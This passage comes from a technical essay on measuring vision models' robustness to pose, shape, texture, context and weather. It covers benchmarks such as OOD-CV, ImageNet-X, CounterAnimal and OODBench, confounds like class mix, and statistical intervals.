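A₀ and A₁ are the overall accuracies on the ordinary set and the factor group. For each class, a₀ and a₁ are the accuracies in the two sets, and w₀ and w₁ are the class's shares of the pictures. The sum on the left measures how much worse the model does on the same classes, which might be due to the factor. The sum on the right, the composition part, comes only from the different mix of classes.

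Here is an invented example with two classes:

| | Ordinary pictures: share | Accuracy | Texture pictures: share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 80% | 95% | 40% | 90% |
| Chairs | 20% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 100% | 72% |

The reported drop would be 18 points, although neither class lost more than 10. Lower accuracy within the classes accounts for 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × (−10) = −8 points, and the change in class proportions accounts for −0.4 × 95 + 0.4 × 70 = −10 points. More than half of the apparent effect of texture therefore comes from the larger share of chairs.

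The split depends slightly on which mix is used for the weights. With the ordinary shares, the within-class part would be −6 points and the composition part −12. Researchers should therefore state which mix they used, and it makes sense to choose the one expected in practice.

Zhao and colleagues give class counts for both versions but no accuracy for each class and factor, so the split cannot be calculated for OOD-CV. About 38% of the context group's class mix shifted between the two versions. If this shift alone caused the 13.6-point drop in accuracy, the classes that gained share would have to score, on average, about 36 points lower (13.6 / 0.38) than those that lost it.

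| Factor | Change in score | Share of class mix that shifted | Classes that gained most | Required gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | −13.6 points | 38% | Buses, chairs | 36 points |
| Texture | −8.6 points | 38% | Dining tables, chairs | 23 points |
| Shape | −4.5 points | 43% | Chairs, aeroplanes | 11 points |

The class mix could plausibly explain most of the change for shape and texture. Furniture rose from 16% to 51% of the texture pictures, and classifiers can easily mislabel it because chairs, sofas and dining tables often stand together. A picture cropped to a dining table usually contains chairs too. The 36-point gap for context is much harder to explain this way, particularly as furniture's share of the context pictures fell from 31% to 25%. Either something else must have made the new context pictures harder, or the new training must have made the network more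 dependent on context.

The mix also affects comparisons within one version. Suppose ResNet-50 is 10 points worse on ordinary furniture than on ordinary vehicles. Furniture makes up 22% of version 2's in-distribution test set, so removing the part of each drop that comes from the mix would change the drops as follows.

| Factor | Furniture in group | Reported drop | Drop without composition part |
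|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 25% | 18.8 points | 18.5 points |
| Texture | 51% | 16.3 points | 13.4 points |
| Shape | 40% | 15.2 points | 13.4 points |
| Weather | 6% | 12.4 points | 14.0 points |
| Pose | 14% | 7.8 points | 8.7 points |

Weather would move from fourth place to second. The 10 points are an assumption, but a difference that large between types of object would not be unusual.

No formula can correct for a missing class. The 2022 weather group has no furniture, so researchers should compare its score with ordinary accuracy on the seven vehicle classes, not all ten classes. If furniture is harder to recognize than vehicles, including it lowers the ordinary accuracy and makes the drop look too small.

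### How many photographs a score needs

The 2022 context group contains only four buses. If a model recognises three of them, its score is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 95%. These limits come from the Wilson formula, which works better than the usual margin of error for small groups:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of pictures and z is 1.96.

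Dividing a factor into finer conditions quickly leads to the same problem. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel and colleagues split 500 OOD-CV photographs by type of weather and tested a ResNet-50 on them. The intervals below are calculated from their counts.

| Weather | Photographs | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% | 65 to 75% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% | 55 to 76% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% | 43 to 79% |
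| Uncertain | 129 | 66.7% | 58 to 74% |

Fog looks hardest, but there were only 24 foggy pictures. The network got 15 right, and two more correct answers would have put fog level with snow. Reliably detecting a true difference of eight points would take more than 500 photographs of each type. The 24 pictures are probably also unusually foggy, because CLIP sorted the photographs by how well they matched a description of each type and tended to leave slightly doubtful ones in the uncertain group. Photographs of light fog would often have ended up there.

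Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out small groups. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) uses only the ten ImageNet-X factors with enough test pictures. When pictures are grouped by their top factor, the smallest of these ten groups is "larger", with 151 pictures, which still leaves a margin of error of up to eight points either way. Both kinds of occlusion are excluded, although occlusion was among the factors with the highest error ratios. A minimum group size makes the remaining scores more reliable, but it removes rare conditions, which are often the ones a robustness test is meant to cover. Other occlusion tests have also had limited data. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) criticises earlier tests for using few classes and few real examples.

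Published error figures can make a score look more certain than it is. Zhao and colleagues print an error of ±0.1 to ±0.5 points beside most of their classification scores in version 2, but this covers only how much the result varied when they retrained the network. Chance in which photographs they found adds a 95% margin of 2.3 points for the 1,643 context pictures and 2.5 for the 1,382 texture pictures. With that included, the differences between context and texture and between texture and shape are too small to distinguish from chance.

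Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested whether four groups of models, such as those trained with and without labels, differed in their error ratios. A significant result means that the groups differ on these photographs. The test cannot show whether another 283 texture photographs would give the same ratios, because every model was tested on the same 283.

### Factors that are tied together

More photographs would narrow the intervals but might not remove the confounds. Falling snow usually comes with white ground, which changes the context, and it often settles on the object, which changes the object's texture and outline. A car built to look like a hot dog has an unusual shape, but it also tends to be painted the colours of bread and sausage.

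Zhao and colleagues removed pictures with several unusual factors. The discarded examples published with the 2022 version all combine an unusual context with an unusual shape, pose or texture. Snow is harder to isolate this way because it also changes the background. Discarding every weather picture with an unusual background would remove most pictures of snow-covered roads, but if annotators keep them, the weather score includes some of the effect of context.

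Pose, shape, texture, context and weather don't vary independently in the photographs that people take and post, which are the only ones a web search can find. A collection of these photographs may therefore not isolate one factor, even if that factor could be varied alone. The argument for the single-factor design is that an image shows a three-dimensional scene whose components can change separately. This is true of many physical changes. For example, somebody can repaint a car without altering its shape, or turn it over without altering the weather.

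One reasonable definition of varying "one factor only" is that the value of that factor lies outside the reference distribution while the values of all the others lie inside it. This definition fails, for example, when familiar values appear in an unfamiliar combination. Suppose the training pictures include plenty of buses, all in dry weather, and plenty of snow, but only around cars. A bus in snow then has no single unusual property, yet the training pictures never show that combination. Zhao and colleagues probably had to deal with such cases when they removed training pictures that resembled the test pictures, because whether snow counts as "in" the training set can depend on the class.

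The definition also fails when two factors overlap in meaning. Snow lying on the road belongs to both the weather and the surroundings, so no photograph can change one and leave the other alone. A benchmark can still measure something narrower, which is how much accuracy a model loses when it snows, including the effects of white ground, covered roofs and dim light. Separating the effect of snow from that of the changed surroundings needs a further comparison, for example with cars photographed on a white salt flat in clear weather. If a model scored 90% on ordinary roads, 82% on the salt flat and 70% in snow, white ground would account for perhaps 8 of the 20 points lost in snow, provided that a salt flat is otherwise a fair substitute for a snowy road.

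Even context alone can cover two different effects. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, distinguish settings where the background is irrelevant from those where it helps to identify an ambiguous object. A clear photograph of a boat in a car park tests whether a model can ignore a misleading background, while a blurred boat on water tests whether it can use a helpful one. A model that ignored all backgrounds would do well on the first picture and badly on the second, so low reliance on context isn't always a strength.

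Shape is the hardest factor to isolate in photographs. Researchers can compare an ordinary chair with one shaped like a hand, but the chairs also differ in material, designer and usual surroundings. A shape score can show how well a model handles the oddly shaped objects in the set, but it can't separate the effect of shape from the effects of those other differences. To isolate shape, researchers would have to build both chairs from the same material and photograph them in the same place.

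### Remedies and what they cost

Pairing photographs, as ACDC does by returning to the same streets, removes the most confounds at once. It also gives more precise results for the same number of photographs. Suppose 500 cars appear in both clear weather and fog, and a model recognises 60 of them only in clear weather and 10 only in fog. Its accuracy drops by 10 percentage points, for example from 85% to 75%. The 95% margin of error for that drop is about 3.2 points, compared with 4.9 for two sets of 500 unrelated cars. Without pairing, researchers would need about 2.4 times as many photographs for the same precision. But they can only pair photographs when they can change the condition or wait for it to change, which rules out most comparisons of shape.

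Reweighting by class is the easiest improvement for existing collections. Researchers calculate accuracy for each class and weight the results by the class shares of the ordinary test set, Σ w₀a₁. This removes the effect of class composition but gives a lot of weight to classes with few pictures. Buses make up 16% of version 2's in-distribution test set. If the 2022 context group were given the same mix, its four bus pictures would determine 16% of the score, or four percentage points each. Reweighting by class also doesn't correct for differences in object size or picture quality.

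Instead of discarding pictures with several unusual properties, researchers could label every property and estimate the effects together. A common method is logistic regression:

logit(P(correct)) = c + β₁·pose + β₂·weather + β₃·context + …

Here c is a separate starting value for each class, and each factor is 1 if it is unusual and 0 otherwise. If β₂ is −0.7, unusual weather roughly halves the odds of a correct answer for pictures that match on every other label. Extra terms can test whether two factors amplify each other. ImageNet-X already has several labels per picture, so this analysis would be easy to try there.

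Regression works poorly when factors nearly always appear together. If the labels for snow and unusual context have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated effect is about five times what it would be if they were unrelated, so researchers need about five times as many pictures for the same precision. If every snowy picture has white ground, regression cannot separate their effects, however many pictures there are. Regression also cannot correct for factors that nobody labelled. Including white ground as a separate factor removes part of snow's effect from the estimate, which is right only for some questions.

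Rating the severity of OOD-CV's photographs on a scale like the one in WildDash 2 would help with shifting standards. Comparing old and new context pictures with equal ratings would then show whether the new ones are harder because they are stranger. Ratings can't put different factors on one scale, though, because degrees of rotation and thickness of fog have no common unit. Researchers therefore can't say in general which factor is hardest until they decide how strong a change in each factor should count as equal.

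Human accuracy is one possible scale for comparing the difficulty of different groups of photographs. If people recognise 95% of the objects in both a group of foggy pictures and a group of odd poses, the two groups are equally hard for people, and a difference in a model's scores is easier to interpret. A low human score would also reveal photographs in which nobody could identify the object. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* uses data of this kind for digitally altered pictures, with about 83,000 human answers covering twelve types of alteration at different strengths. Collecting such data for OOD-CV would take about 55 hours in total if five people spent five seconds on each of version 2's 7,983 photographs, compared with some 2,000 hours for the existing annotation. The results would depend on how long people could look, and equal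 human scores would not remove confounds from either group.

Every factor score should also have an interval showing how much it could vary with the choice of pictures. *Interpretable machine learning and signal processing for automated reading and quality control* gives 95% intervals for a model trained to find the reading window on one design of diagnostic test cassette and tested on only 33 pictures of a cassette with a different shape. The intervals come from *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample of the same size from the pictures, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score, here 1,000 times. Bootstrapping is easy to apply to any benchmark and can include variation between training runs. It cannot add variety that the collection lacks, so these intervals apply to pictures like the 33, not to cassettes of every shape.

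### Control and realism compared

The table ranks the main ways of obtaining test pictures, with 1 as the best. Rendered and generated images have separate rows because software controls them to different degrees. "Control" means how well the design changes one factor while holding the others fixed. "Realism" means how closely the pictures resemble those a model would process in actual use.

| Design | Control | Realism | Main remaining problem |
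|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered images | 1 | 6 | Artificial look and a range chosen by the researcher |
| Staged photographs | 2 | 4 | Few objects or artificial settings |
| Generated images | 3 | 5 | Unintended changes that come with the intended one |
| Repeated routes | 4 | 2 | Traffic, season and camera exposure also change |
| Web search for one factor | 5 | 3 | Different objects, classes and picture quality in each group |
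| Labels added later | 6 | 1 | Several differences in most pictures |

These ranks are judgements about typical examples, and individual datasets can differ. ObjectNet has more realistic rooms than most staged sets but less control, while Nordland controls the camera's position better than many staged sets. Generated images would rank lower for control if their unintended changes were found to be large.

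Searching the web for photographs isolates one factor better than labelling existing photographs afterwards, but only because people removed the pictures that were unusual in several obvious ways. Labelling afterwards could work better if every property had reliable labels, because regression can adjust for labelled differences but not for unlabelled ones. Labels for object size, visible area and image quality would therefore improve OOD-CV more than another few thousand photographs collected in the same way.

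## What factor scores show about foundation models

OOD-CV's test photographs are unusual relative to PASCAL3D+ because annotators removed the training pictures that looked too much like them. Nobody can check a web-scale training set by eye in this way, since looking at two billion pictures for one second each would take more than 60 years. A set of that size also contains many examples of rare things. If one picture in a million shows a car on its roof, two billion pictures include 2,000 of them. A foundation model that recognises overturned cars may have seen many in training, so its high score may reflect familiarity with the factor rather than robustness to it.

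A model that handles fog because its training data included many foggy photographs may still fail in conditions that are rare on the web, such as the view from a camera mounted under a lorry. The reason it handles fog therefore matters for predicting how it will perform in those conditions, though it hardly matters to somebody who only wants the model to recognise foggy cars.

### Searching the training data

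The most direct test of familiarity would be to train the same model twice, once on all the data and once without the foggy pictures, and compare the two fog scores. This requires a second training run and a reliable way to find the foggy pictures, which is difficult because many of their captions don't mention fog.

An easier check is to search the training data for the test pictures. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work that found existing out-of-distribution benchmarks in CLIP's training data. They argue that this contamination makes CLIP look more robust than models trained only on ImageNet.

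In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) made a similar check for vision-language models. They collected a set of difficult pairs, each a picture and the name of an object in it, and calculated what share had a match in a model's training data. They counted the set as OOD for a model if the upper 95% confidence limit of this share was at most 5%, and they report that the set met this criterion for 49 of 50 models.

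This is good evidence that most of the models had not seen these particular pairs, but weak evidence that the pictures were unusual for them. A training set can lack every test photograph of a bus in snow and still contain thousands of other photographs of buses in snow. Some of *OODBench*'s photographs come from the validation set of COCO, which Lin and colleagues list among the datasets often used to train vision-language models. The validation pictures are in-distribution for a model trained on COCO's training pictures.

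*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* proposes a way to estimate how well a training set covers each factor. A fixed network such as ResNet-50 turns each ImageNet-X picture with a given factor label into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the factor. A program then assigns each training picture to the factor with the nearest average and counts the pictures per factor. The method takes little enough compute to use on large datasets, but its accuracy is doubtful. The pose average, for example, combines thousands of pictures of very different objects, so it is probably close to the average of all ImageNet pictures. The assignments may then depend more on what a picture shows than on what is unusual about it. Researchers could test the method on photographs whose unusual factor is known, such as those in OOD-CV.

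### CLIP on ten ImageNet-X factors

Factor scores can show where a model is strong or weak compared with other models of similar quality, even without a known reference distribution. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) used the factor labels of ImageNet-X to compare 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models. Their follow-up, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, expanded the comparison to 84 zero-shot CLIP models, partly to include models with low and medium accuracy.

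For each of ten factors, one study plotted a model's accuracy on the pictures with that factor against its accuracy on all of ImageNet-X. This is a form of effective robustness, with overall accuracy as the baseline.

| CLIP compared with ImageNet models of similar overall accuracy | Factors |
|---|---|
| Better | Subcategory, smaller, colour, shape, texture, larger |
| Worse | Pose, partial view |
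| About the same | Background |

The written results do not place pattern, the tenth factor, in any of these groups. The smaller study had already found the same strengths and weaknesses. The larger study does not independently confirm them, because it uses the same photographs and many of the same models.

An average hides this pattern because the strengths and weaknesses cancel out. When each picture is counted only under its top factor, the ten factors are the ten largest groups. The six factors on which CLIP did better then make up about 20% of the pictures, and pose and partial view make up 34%. The figures below combine these real shares with invented accuracies.

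| Pictures | Share | ImageNet model | CLIP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six factors on which CLIP did better | 20% | 70% | 75% |
| Pose and partial view | 34% | 80% | 77% |
| All others | 46% | 76% | 76% |
| Overall | 100% | 76% | 76% |

The two models have the same overall accuracy but make different mistakes. The example also reveals a limitation of the method. If two models have equal overall accuracy, then

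Σ share × (CLIP's accuracy − ImageNet model's accuracy) = 0

where the sum runs over all groups of pictures. A model that does better on some factors therefore has to do worse on others. Here a five-point advantage on the six factors requires a loss of only three points on pose and partial view. CLIP's weakness on pose is thus a weakness relative to its own average. A CLIP model with higher overall accuracy could still recognise more objects in unusual poses than an ImageNet model does.

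The mix of classes may also contribute, since ImageNet-X's pose scores partly reflect how well a model distinguishes dog breeds. ImageNet models learn from breed labels, while many web captions probably just use the word "dog". If CLIP is worse at naming breeds, its pose score will be lower even if it handles poses well. Recalculating the pose scores without the dog classes would test this explanation.

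The source of the training data also affected the results. CLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, did better on shape than models trained on WIT, the dataset that OpenAI collected for the original CLIP. The WIT models did better on pose and background. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pictures all followed the same trend between factor scores and overall accuracy, so adding pictures from one source seems to raise the factor scores only in step with overall accuracy. Changing the source can change which factors a model does poorly on. Tu and colleagues did not establish which property of the two datasets causes the difference.

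In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet did better than zero-shot ones on pattern and partial view but worse on texture and larger objects. A test with artificial pictures may explain the texture result. Each picture combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. *Shape bias* is the share of correct answers that follow the shape. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered one CLIP model's shape bias from 57.5% to 40.1%, which means the model relied more on texture. Fine-tuning that kept CLIP's original method of matching pictures with text left shape bias at 56.1%, so the ImageNet pictures are probably not the main cause of the drop.

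Shape bias also depends on the resolution of the pictures used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning one type of model with pictures 384 pixels wide instead of 224 raised its ImageNet accuracy from 83% to 85% but lowered its shape bias from 45% to 33%. Shape bias was lower at the higher resolution in all seven pairs of models tested. Developers who choose a model by its ImageNet accuracy could therefore unknowingly pick one that relies more on texture.

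### CounterAnimal and the choice of backgrounds

CLIP did about as well as expected on ImageNet-X's background factor, but Wang and colleagues found large drops on CounterAnimal, their set of animal photographs sorted by background. They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed pictures that were unclear or in which the animal was small or mostly hidden, then labelled the backgrounds by hand with terms such as snow, grass, water and sky.

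Next, they ran a CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the "hard" group. The finished set covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The table gives some examples, with the accuracy of the CLIP model used to form the groups.

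| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

Wang and colleagues describe the easy backgrounds as common and the hard ones as less common, but they chose both by CLIP's accuracy, not by how often each background occurs. A tree, for example, is a normal place for a vulture. Several pairs also differ in more than background. A vulture or flamingo in the sky is flying, with its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree is usually perched with its wings folded. The accuracy drops for these birds therefore combine the effects of background and pose.

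The selection also biases the comparison with ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues found that ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP models between the easy and hard groups, and conclude that they are more robust to these backgrounds. But the hard backgrounds were the ones on which one CLIP model did worst, so other CLIP models were likely to do badly on them too. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, because its creators used ImageNet-trained networks to select the pictures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they built their set to expose CLIP's weaknesses. It does, but it cannot show which kind of model relies more on backgrounds in general. For a fairer comparison, researchers could choose backgrounds by how rarely each animal appears on them, without running any model.

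The model used to choose the photographs, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million LAION pictures, lost 30.2 points. Two models of the same design trained on other data lost 24.2 and 23.5, so roughly six points of its drop may be specific to that model. Chance in the choice of photographs could also inflate the drops for all models. Each animal has on average about 160 easy and 130 hard pictures, so the difference between an animal's two scores has a standard error of about six points. If an animal's hard group happens to include more blurred pictures, every model will score lower on it. Testing the models on new photographs of the same animals on the same backgrounds would show how much of the drop remains.

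The models in the next table range from small to very large, in the order B, L, H, G and bigG. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the factor by which the hard backgrounds multiply the odds of a correct answer. A value of 1 would mean the backgrounds had no effect.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points | 0.42 |
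| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points | 0.42 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 points | 0.45 |
| ViT-G/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 points | 0.42 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points | 0.47 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 points | 0.48 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points | 0.40 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points | 0.48 |

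Hard backgrounds more than halve the odds of a correct answer for every model in the table. The effect is almost the same for the smallest and largest LAION models, and among OpenAI's two models the larger one is affected more. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models are more robust. The drop in accuracy does shrink by almost half from the smallest LAION model to the largest, but mostly because larger models recognise more animals on all backgrounds.

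More data from the same source helped little. For ViT-L/14, increasing the training set from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pictures reduced the drop from 17.6 to 16.0 points. Training on DataComp, a more carefully filtered collection with half as many pictures, reduced it to 9.4. Part of that improvement comes from higher overall accuracy, since the odds factor rose only from 0.42 to 0.48.

### Objects with unusual neighbours

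A more recent test avoids using a model to choose the photographs. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, compared COCO photographs in which an object appears with its usual neighbours, such as a toaster with a microwave, with photographs in which it appears with unusual ones, such as a toaster with a car. They measured how typical each pair of classes a and b is by

NPMI(a, b) = ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))] / −ln p(a, b)

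where p(a) is the share of COCO training pictures that contain a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. NPMI stands for normalised pointwise mutual information. It is 0 if two objects appear together as often as chance would predict, approaches 1 if they always appear together and is −1 if they never do. Suppose toasters appear in 1% of pictures, microwaves in 2% and both together in 0.5%. Chance would put them together in only 0.02%, so the ratio is 25 and the NPMI is about 0.61.

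For each class, the researchers took roughly the most typical and least typical fifths of its neighbours. They selected validation pictures that contained neighbours from one group but none from the other. Every model they tested did worse on pictures with the least typical neighbours.

| Model | Gap between usual and unusual neighbours |
|---|---|
| DINOv3, linear probe | 8.6 points |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 9.5 points |
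| OpenCLIP, zero-shot | 11.0 points |
| Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts | 6.3 points |

Gairola and colleagues scored DINOv3, CLIP and Grounding DINO with different measures, so the gaps of these models are not directly comparable. They scored CLIP and OpenCLIP with the same measure and used networks of the same size. OpenCLIP had a larger gap, even though it had learned from about five times as many pictures. They conclude that more pretraining data does not solve the problem, but this pair of models is weak evidence on its own because their training data came from different sources. The researchers also found that larger models had smaller gaps, but every model still had one.

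COCO's training pictures determine which neighbours count as usual here, but CLIP and DINOv3 learned from other pictures. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers divided the same COCO photographs again using the frequencies in Objects365, a different collection. The gaps shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points in the models they rechecked, but none disappeared.

Photographs that show an object beside unusual neighbours may also differ in other ways, such as the object being smaller or partly hidden. The researchers therefore generated pictures in which they could choose the neighbours, and asked people to name everything they saw in 200 of them. People found the main object in 98.3% of the pictures that showed it alone and 97.3% of those that showed it with objects never seen beside it in COCO. A DINOv3 model fine-tuned on COCO fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. Since people could still recognise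 the objects, the model's failures were not due to badly generated pictures.

Part of this weakness came from the fine-tuning data. When the researchers added training pictures with extra objects pasted in, including many unlikely combinations, the model found the main object in 97.0% of the generated pictures that showed it beside unusual objects. The same training narrowed the gap on real photographs only from 5.5 to 3.9 points. Both the weakness and the improvement were therefore smaller on photographs than on generated pictures.

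### What is known about DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2

Separate OOD-CV scores for pose, shape, texture, context and weather are hard to find for DINOv2, DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and recent multimodal models. Running the models on version 2's 7,983 photographs would take little compute, but the scores could be hard to interpret because choosing among ten very different classes may be too easy for a current model. A model with 96% accuracy on the 1,643 context pictures, for example, would make only about 66 mistakes, and wrong labels could account for many of them. To measure the effect of context, researchers would also need to test uncropped pictures.

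*PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on pose from real photographs. It tests whether a model's features reveal how an object is turned, rather than whether the model recognizes the object. It uses renders of 125 objects, such as toys, household items and industrial parts, each shown from 162 known angles. For each of 20,042 views of these objects in real photographs, it checks whether the renders with the most similar features show the object at a similar angle. It covers 31 models, including versions of DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP.

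Larger models did not reliably perform better. The small DINOv3, with 21 million parameters, did better on real photographs than the largest DINOv2, with 1.1 billion. Performance also depended on which layer of the network the features came from. A middle layer matched poses best on rendered test pictures, while a deeper layer did best on real photographs. Researchers who test only the last layer may therefore underestimate how much a model has learned about pose.

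A high score on *PoseBench* does not mean that a model recognises objects in unusual poses. A perfect classifier could give a chair the same features from every angle. It would recognise the chair in any pose, but its features could not be used to work out the angle. Yeasmin and colleagues point out that many training methods encourage features to stay the same when the pose changes. Their results show that the features still contain some information about pose, but do not show how that information affects recognition.

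Matching points between two views of the same object or scene tests whether a model recognises the same part from another angle, which is closer to what a classifier must do. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, DINOv2 was the best model overall at this task. Convolutional CLIP models did better than transformer ones, especially when the viewpoint changed a lot. These results suggest that DINOv2 may handle changes of viewpoint better than most CLIP models, but only a classification test on unusual poses could confirm this.

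### Hard photographs without a named factor

*OODBench* tests newer types of model than OOD-CV, but its scores do not show which factor causes a mistake. Lin and colleagues took photographs from COCO and three other datasets, two of them made for driving research. They used CLIP and BLIP-2, another model that matches pictures with text, to measure how well each labelled object's name fitted the picture. A model marked an object as OOD if the score was below a threshold or another class name fitted better. Objects marked by both models form the hard group, and those marked by only one form the simple group. Together, the groups have about 40,000 yes-or-no questions.

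The researchers asked ten vision-language models whether each picture contained the object. They also asked the question in the negative, so that a model could not beat the 50% expected from guessing by always answering yes.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Simple group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |
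| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |

These models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so their scores are an outdated measure of what AI can do. A more lasting problem is that the selection method combines several factors. Lin and colleagues define OOD objects as those that have little to do with the main subject of the picture or have an unusual form, and they do not report separate scores for the two groups. The first group mixes context, size and position, and the second could include unusual shapes, poses and textures.

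Many of the objects may be ordinary. In a picture of a table with a cup and a fork on it, only one of the three names can fit best, so if all three are among the class names compared, the rule marks the other two objects as OOD. The hard group therefore probably contains many small or inconspicuous objects in everyday scenes. Testing on them is still useful, since a car's vision system must not overlook a small pedestrian, but it doesn't show how a model handles unfamiliar conditions.

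Using CLIP to select the photographs seems to matter less here than in CounterAnimal. When the researchers replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other models that match pictures with text, accuracy changed by about two points or less for the four vision-language models they retested. So the selected objects are hard for several kinds of model, though this result doesn't show why.

Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. It raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard group from 63.5% to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy even on ordinary pairs, from 92.0% to 78.1%. With factor labels, researchers could check whether, for example, reasoning helps with odd shapes but not with objects too small to see clearly.

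### Whether scale removes the weaknesses

These results may mean that larger models and more data improve scores on all factors together, and that further progress will remove any remaining weaknesses. The close link between overall accuracy and factor scores in ImageNet-X supports this reading, as do the smaller drops of larger CLIP models on CounterAnimal. *From What to How* (2025) looked for pictures that CLIP wrongly associates with a class, for instance because they share a typical background, and measured how reliably CLIP gave higher scores to pictures that belong to the class. Larger CLIP models did consistently better, which also supports this reading.

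Larger models do not always do better, however. *CNS-Bench*, which uses generated pictures, tested five sizes of DeiT3 and measured how much each model's errors increased under the changes, relative to the increase for AlexNet, an early network. From smallest to largest, the values were 0.75, 0.76, 0.61, 0.57 and 0.58, so most of the improvement came between the second and third sizes. The researchers attribute part of the gain to larger models being more accurate on ordinary pictures.

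The other interpretation is that weaknesses in pose and context persist as models and training sets grow. For pose, the evidence from photographs is limited. CLIP's pose scores on ImageNet-X are low relative to its own average, involve mostly everyday poses and may partly reflect dog breeds. Models fail much more often on rendered images, but mainly at angles that people seldom photograph. A lasting weakness in such poses is plausible because collecting more web pictures adds few examples of them, but confirming it would require photographs of the same objects in ordinary and unusual poses.

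The case for context is stronger. Models trained in very different ways all did worse when COCO objects had unusual neighbours, and hard backgrounds reduced the odds of a correct answer by about the same proportion for small and large CLIP models. CLIP's normal result on the background factor of ImageNet-X does not contradict this, because that factor covers mostly everyday backgrounds. Weather fits neither reading neatly, because DINOv2 models did well in ACDC's fog but still did poorly at night.

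Whether the weakness in context counts as lasting also depends on how researchers measure it. Suppose hard backgrounds continue to multiply the odds of a correct answer by 0.45, and a future model recognises 99% of animals on easy backgrounds. Its odds would fall from 99 to about 45 on hard backgrounds, and its accuracy would fall to 97.8%. That drop of 1.2 points would be too small to notice in most averages, but the model would make more than twice as many mistakes on hard backgrounds as on easy ones.
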